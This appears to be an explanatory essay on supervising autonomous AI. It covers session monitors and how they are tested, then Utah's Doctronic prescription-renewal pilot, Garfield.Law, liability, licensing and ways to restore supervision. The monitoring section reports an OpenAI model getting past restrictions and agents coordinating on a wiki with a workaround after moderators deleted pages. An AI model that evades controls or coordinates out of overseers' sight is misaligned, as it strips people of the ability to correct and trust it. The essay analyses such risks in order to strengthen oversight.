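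### Can an AI watch an AI?

Only software can read so many actions as they happen, and a monitor that follows a whole session can detect combinations of actions that people would miss when approving each action separately. People need to review only the sessions it flags. Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 sessions, ten of which contain serious misconduct, and flags nine of those ten along with 1% of the harmless sessions. The reviewer receives about 109 alerts. At ten minutes each, reviewing them takes about 18 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for reviewing every session.

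Only nine of those 109 alerts are real, though. A reviewer who has dismissed 11 false alarms may well dismiss the twelfth alert too, and the alerts would then have the same problem as permission requests. Developers can make the monitor less sensitive, but it will then miss more real problems. OpenAI described the first version of its monitor as deliberately cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less.

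Who receives the alert also matters. In OpenAI's system, the user decides whether the session should continue, but also wants the task finished. That is reasonable when the agent may have wasted time, but an alert about a possible break-in at another organisation should go to someone with no stake in the result.

A monitor may also share the agent's faults, and so miss its mistakes, if both come from the same model or learned from much the same data. Ghanem cites research in which AI models judging text recognised and favoured their own output. He argues that buying the monitor from another company doesn't guarantee independence, because the two companies may license the same model or train on the same public data. His broader claim is that related models will fail together when they write, defend and test software, but he presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured across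 all three roles.

Some checks don't depend on a language model's judgement. For example, a rule can block every connection outside an approved list, even when the agent has a plausible reason for making one. Such rules cover only the dangers that someone foresaw, and OpenAI's model got past restrictions of roughly this kind. They therefore work best alongside a monitor that looks for attempts to evade them.

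Developers can test a monitor by planting attacks and counting how many it misses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones Anthropic's classifier would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

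A monitor that reads each session separately, however accurately, can miss what several agents do together. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI agents that had been leaving messages on a German wiki. Researchers who studied the activity say that when the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June 2026, one agent posted a workaround for the others. A monitor would have to compare sessions to recognise this as coordination.

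An alert should include the user's exact instruction, the few actions that seem to break it and what the agent will do next, so that the person who receives it can check it in minutes. The "high risk" label that Dutch benefit officials got is too little information. The agent should stay paused during the check, and the person checking should be able to stop it with a switch that neither the agent nor the monitor controls, in case both are wrong.

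## Who answers for the decisions, and who may end or restore supervision?

A person with the power to stop an AI system may get the blame when it does harm, even if she had little chance of preventing it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish called someone in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the technology and the organisations behind it.

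One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve had closed, but the light indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Other readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators cut the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Much of the blame fell on them. But operators at another plant with the same make of reactor had made a similar mistake 18 months earlier, and the manufacturer hadn't passed on a clear warning.

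Sometimes the nearest human is at fault. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. Federal investigators concluded that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They also found that Uber had contributed by supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

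### How responsibility moves when supervision changes

A reviewer can fairly answer for an error if she had the authority, information and time to catch it. If she lacked any of these, whoever designed her job is mostly responsible. The table applies this to a clinic that renews prescriptions. Courts have their own rules and may divide liability differently.

| Form of supervision | What the reviewer can fairly answer for | What the deployer answers for |
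|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | Errors that a careful check of the file would reveal | Caseloads that rule out a careful check, and missing records |
| Independent second reading | Her own reading | How the clinic settles disagreements |
| Time window for veto | Errors in the cases she opened | Cases that nobody had time to open |
| Escalation of flagged cases | Her decisions on those cases | The rules for flagging, and every case that went through |
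| Retrospective review or sampling audit | Failing to report an error she found | Harm done before the review, and patterns that nobody acted on |
| Review on appeal | A fair hearing | Errors that patients had no means of discovering |

In all six arrangements, the developer answers for faults in the software and for known limits it didn't disclose. Doctronic is both developer and deployer in Utah, so an injured patient there wouldn't have to work out which of two companies was at fault.

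As supervision shrinks, the deployer becomes responsible for more. Suppose the AI renews a blood thinner for a patient whose kidneys are failing. If a physician approved the renewal without asking for a recent kidney test, she shares the blame. If the clinic had stopped checking renewals in advance, no physician made a mistake on this one, but somebody decided that the checks could stop. The clinic should record that person's name and the evidence they relied on.

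### What Utah and England require

Doctronic's renewals go out under a physician's name. Under the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division won't discipline a clinician who works for Doctronic merely for being the named prescriber. This protection applies only if the clinician relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient or another health provider. It prevents one kind of moral crumple zone, in which a physician loses her licence just because her name was on a renewal she never saw.

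The waiver apparently doesn't protect a physician who reviews a renewal, because she does more than let her name be used. It seems reasonable that she could still face discipline for carelessly approving a dangerous renewal. But the lack of protection also means that physicians can avoid this professional risk by not reviewing cases.

Patients keep all their legal remedies against Doctronic. The company is also fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and must protect the two state agencies that signed the agreement from the cost of claims. But a patient may not be able to use those remedies, because she would still have to prove that someone failed to take proper care and that this caused her injury. A court can judge a physician's mistake by asking what a competent physician would have done, but it's less clear what standard it would apply to the software.

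Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the arrangement in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), partly because Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system, which left accountability for errors uncertain. A patient might have rights under the state's agreement with the company but appear to give some of them up by clicking "accept". Utah has since listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among its improvements to the pilot, but its slides don't give the new wording.

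The patient's usual doctor might also have to answer for the AI's decisions. According to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the AI office's director, Zach Boyd, told the state's medical board that individual physicians couldn't opt out, because the choice belonged to the patient. A physician who wrote the original prescription might then have to explain why a patient stayed on a drug that the physician would have stopped.

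When England's solicitors' regulator, the SRA, authorised Garfield.Law, it said that named solicitors would be responsible "for all the system outputs and for anything that goes wrong".

| | Doctronic, Utah | Garfield.Law, England |
|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | Waived for a clinician who is only the named prescriber | Named solicitors remain accountable |
| Claims by injured patients or clients | Remedies against the company remain | Remedies against the firm remain |
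| Insurance | The company has a malpractice policy, which the agreement doesn't specifically require | A minimum level is compulsory |

The English terms are clearer, but they work well only if the named solicitors decide how the system runs and how much of its work to check. A junior solicitor who had to answer for thousands of documents, with no power to slow the system down, would be in the position Elish described.

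There may also be no mistake by an individual to complain about. In February 2026 the regulator authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which assesses whether people qualify for visas and citizenship. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, reports that the lawyer Sönke Lund doubts whether existing complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no lawyer exercised judgement. A client can say that the firm's answer was wrong, but there is no obvious lawyer whose competence can be judged, as there usually would be.

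### What insurance can do

Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard of accountability as a physician. The insurance helps patients because suing a start-up does them little good if the company can't pay. The insurer also has its own reasons to examine the system, and could raise the premium or refuse cover if the company stopped checking the AI's decisions too early.

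Malpractice insurance is designed mainly for separate mistakes by individual doctors, but an AI error can harm many patients at once. Suppose a faulty update harms 200 patients and each has a claim worth $50,000, for a total of $10 million. If the policy pays at most $3 million a year, the insured company has to find the other $7 million, and if it goes bankrupt, the patients may never get that money. An insurer also pays only when someone is legally liable, so having a policy doesn't determine who is liable.

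### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had gone live. Its chair, Alan Smith, a family physician, said he and his colleagues found out from the news, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). When Boyd attended the board's March meeting, several members said the pilot was essentially practising medicine without a licence. KUER reports that Smith feared nobody would act until patients had died.

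On 20 April, 11 of the Medical Board's 14 members signed a letter recommending immediate suspension of the pilot until the two sides could discuss it further. The board argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical decision, because a patient's dose, side effects and other drugs may have changed. It also wanted people with medical backgrounds to review all such proposals before the pilots start.

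The state refused the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It replied that the pilot was already operating safely at the standard of care because a physician was approving every renewal. The department added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the plan included many of their suggestions. It also pointed out that the board's role is advisory, and complained in a footnote that the board should have agreed its recommendation in a public meeting.

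This was a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but it didn't address the board's objection to the later phases, in which renewals would reach pharmacies without that approval. The reply also left out the earlier medical reviewers' overall conclusion, as KUER notes. They may have suggested improvements and still thought the plan unwise. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer advocacy group, wrote to the state in May to support suspension.

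Each side had reasons to distrust the other's judgement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in July that the programme's five overseers were AI specialists and none was a doctor. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours medical AI, told the paper that opposition comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Doctors do have an interest in keeping work that only they may do, and the AI office has a legal mandate to run such trials. Neither fact makes the doctors wrong about blood thinners or the office wrong about the trials' value.

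The board and the AI office then began working together. In June, board members discussed setting up a joint working group, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). One member, the physician assistant James Sutton, observed that the state had asked how to do this before asking whether it should. The board's September agenda, from the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026), included an update from an AI working group. The State of Utah's slides for the board, *AI in Clinical Medicine*, propose that the group review what each AI would do and the evidence for it, and make recommendations to the board.

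A working group gives physicians an earlier say but no veto, since the AI office still decides whether Doctronic moves to the second phase. One compromise would be to leave the decision with the office but require it to publish the group's advice and its own reasons for any disagreement.

### When the company's doctors supply the evidence

The AI office will base its decision largely on how often physicians agree with the AI, and the physicians who reviewed the first five months of requests work for Doctronic. The company can influence the result without anyone lying, because it chooses the reviewers, trains them and decides how long they get for each case. It also supplied the risk ratings for the cases where its physicians disagreed with the AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

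A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo and colleagues, shows how much such an arrangement can matter. Factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. The researchers then assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Utah could use the same remedy for Doctronic's physicians, though nothing suggests that they have falsified anything.

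Mello objected in March that no independent evaluation was planned. The State of Utah now lists one as "initiated", along with outside validation of the data Doctronic reports. The state appears not to have published findings from either, so the agreement figures still depend on the company's own reviewers.

If the evaluators only validate the reported data, they can confirm Doctronic's report that its physicians agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, but they can't learn whether those physicians were right to agree without re-examining the patients' cases. If outside physicians objected to 5% of the renewals that Doctronic's physicians had approved, both groups would have endorsed about 86% of the recommended renewals, rather than 91%. Blind double review would show how much of that 5% was ordinary disagreement between doctors.

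### How a narrow permission can grow

Doctronic's founders hope to extend the system to new prescriptions in low-risk cases, such as antibiotics, if the pilot proves safe (Fortune, 2026). Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he imagines the AI ordering tests and interpreting the results. Mello has warned that such programmes can gradually widen in scope. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, described a "slippery slope" from prescriptions to diagnostic tests (Reason, *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment*, 2026).

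Each extension can look small next to the previous one and still need quite different evidence. A good record on renewing blood-pressure tablets is weak evidence for safely prescribing antibiotics, which requires first deciding whether the patient has a bacterial infection. Needless antibiotics also help resistant bacteria spread, which harms people who never used the service and wouldn't appear in its safety data.

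Testing a narrow task first is a sensible way to learn, so the slippery slope argument is a weak case against holding any trial at all. It is stronger when nobody has to stop and reconsider before a trial expands. Doctronic may not offer anything outside its approved proposal, but the AI office's director can amend that proposal in writing after consulting the licensing division. The agreement doesn't require him to ask the medical board or the public first. A stronger rule would require a new application for each new kind of decision, with its own evidence and a real possibility of refusal.

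### Should an AI need a licence?

Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He doesn't oppose AI prescribing, but he wants AI systems to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who train and sit examinations for years before they may practise. He thinks Utah should have demanded data on prescription refills before the launch. Doctronic had offered a study that compared diagnoses and treatment plans in urgent-care consultations, which is a different task.

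Utah is considering licensing AI systems as one of its long-term options. The federal Food and Drug Administration would evaluate an AI's training, the state would monitor it through a "digital residency", and the state's licensing division would then enforce the rules as it does for doctors. Each system would have a defined scope and a regulator that could restrict it. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license medical AI, many based on a template from the Cicero Institute.

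Other regulators reject the idea of licensing AI. Washington State's medical commission is drafting a policy that only human beings can hold a licence, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). One objection is that a licence works partly because a doctor can lose her income and reputation, which gives her reasons to be careful that software doesn't have. If an AI held the licence, its maker might blame the AI when something went wrong, leaving nobody to discipline.

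A licence also depends on its holder staying much the same, but a company can replace its AI model overnight. Doctors' examinations may be a poor test of AI, since a system can answer hard questions well and still make mistakes that no doctor would. The licensing scheme relies on the FDA, which has authorised no AI chatbots and has signalled a hands-off approach. If existing doctors controlled the licence, they could set the requirements so high that no system ever qualified.

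Most of these problems are smaller if the company holds the licence, for one version of its software and a list of permitted tasks. A named person at the company would answer for the software, and a substantial update would need fresh approval. England's regulator already does part of this. It authorised Garfield.Law as a firm and didn't license the software. This licensing arrangement keeps the most useful part of Bressman's proposal, that a system should show it can do the job before it starts.

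### Taking autonomy back

Either the AI office or Doctronic can end the Utah agreement at any time and for any reason, and the company then loses its protection from licensing enforcement. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the office can demand more detailed reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the plan isn't good enough, the agreement becomes void. The agreement allows only one extension, of up to 12 months, so the pilot can't continue under it beyond October 2027. After that, the pilot can continue only if the state changes the law.

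These powers are broad, but an official must decide to use them. The signed agreement names no event that would automatically require a physician to approve each renewal again. An official who has publicly defended a pilot may hesitate to restrict it, and a company will usually have an explanation for one bad month. A clinic or regulator can partly avoid these problems by deciding in advance which events will restore that requirement.

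| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| An audit of one drug group reaches its alarm level | Physicians approve every renewal in that group again |
| A renewal may have contributed to a death or hospital admission | The system stops renewing that drug until an outside physician has examined the case |
| The developer replaces the model | Physicians approve a new batch of live renewals before any go out alone |
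| The company's safety data is a month late | Physicians approve every renewal until the data arrives |

Some alarms will go off by chance, so the response should be easy to reverse. People are also more willing to act when they can limit the response to one drug or group than when they can only end the whole programme. OpenAI took a similar approach when it paused its long-running agent and later restored limited access under closer monitoring.

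It should be easier to restore supervision than to reduce it, because an unnecessary week of checking usually does less harm than a week of undetected errors. Reducing supervision might require the regulator, the company and an independent physician to agree, while any one of them could restore full review for a few days. In Utah, a pharmacist can send a doubtful prescription renewal to a physician but can't pause the system, even after seeing the same mistake five times in one morning.

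All of this requires people to do the checking. A clinic that has kept only enough reviewers to audit 5% of renewals would need 20 times as much reviewer time to approve every renewal again. If it couldn't find enough reviewers, it would have to choose between leaving patients without tablets and continuing to use a system it no longer trusted.

Restoring physician approval for a group that accounts for 5% of renewals would only about double the workload. For a wider failure, the clinic would need physicians on call who already know the system and have kept up their skills through regular practice. A company that charges $4 per renewal has little reason to pay for physicians it hopes never to use, so a regulator might have to require them as a condition of release. The regulator could also require an annual drill in which every renewal needs a physician's approval for a week. The clinic would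 find out whether it could still handle the full workload, and the regulator would get a fresh set of reviewed cases.
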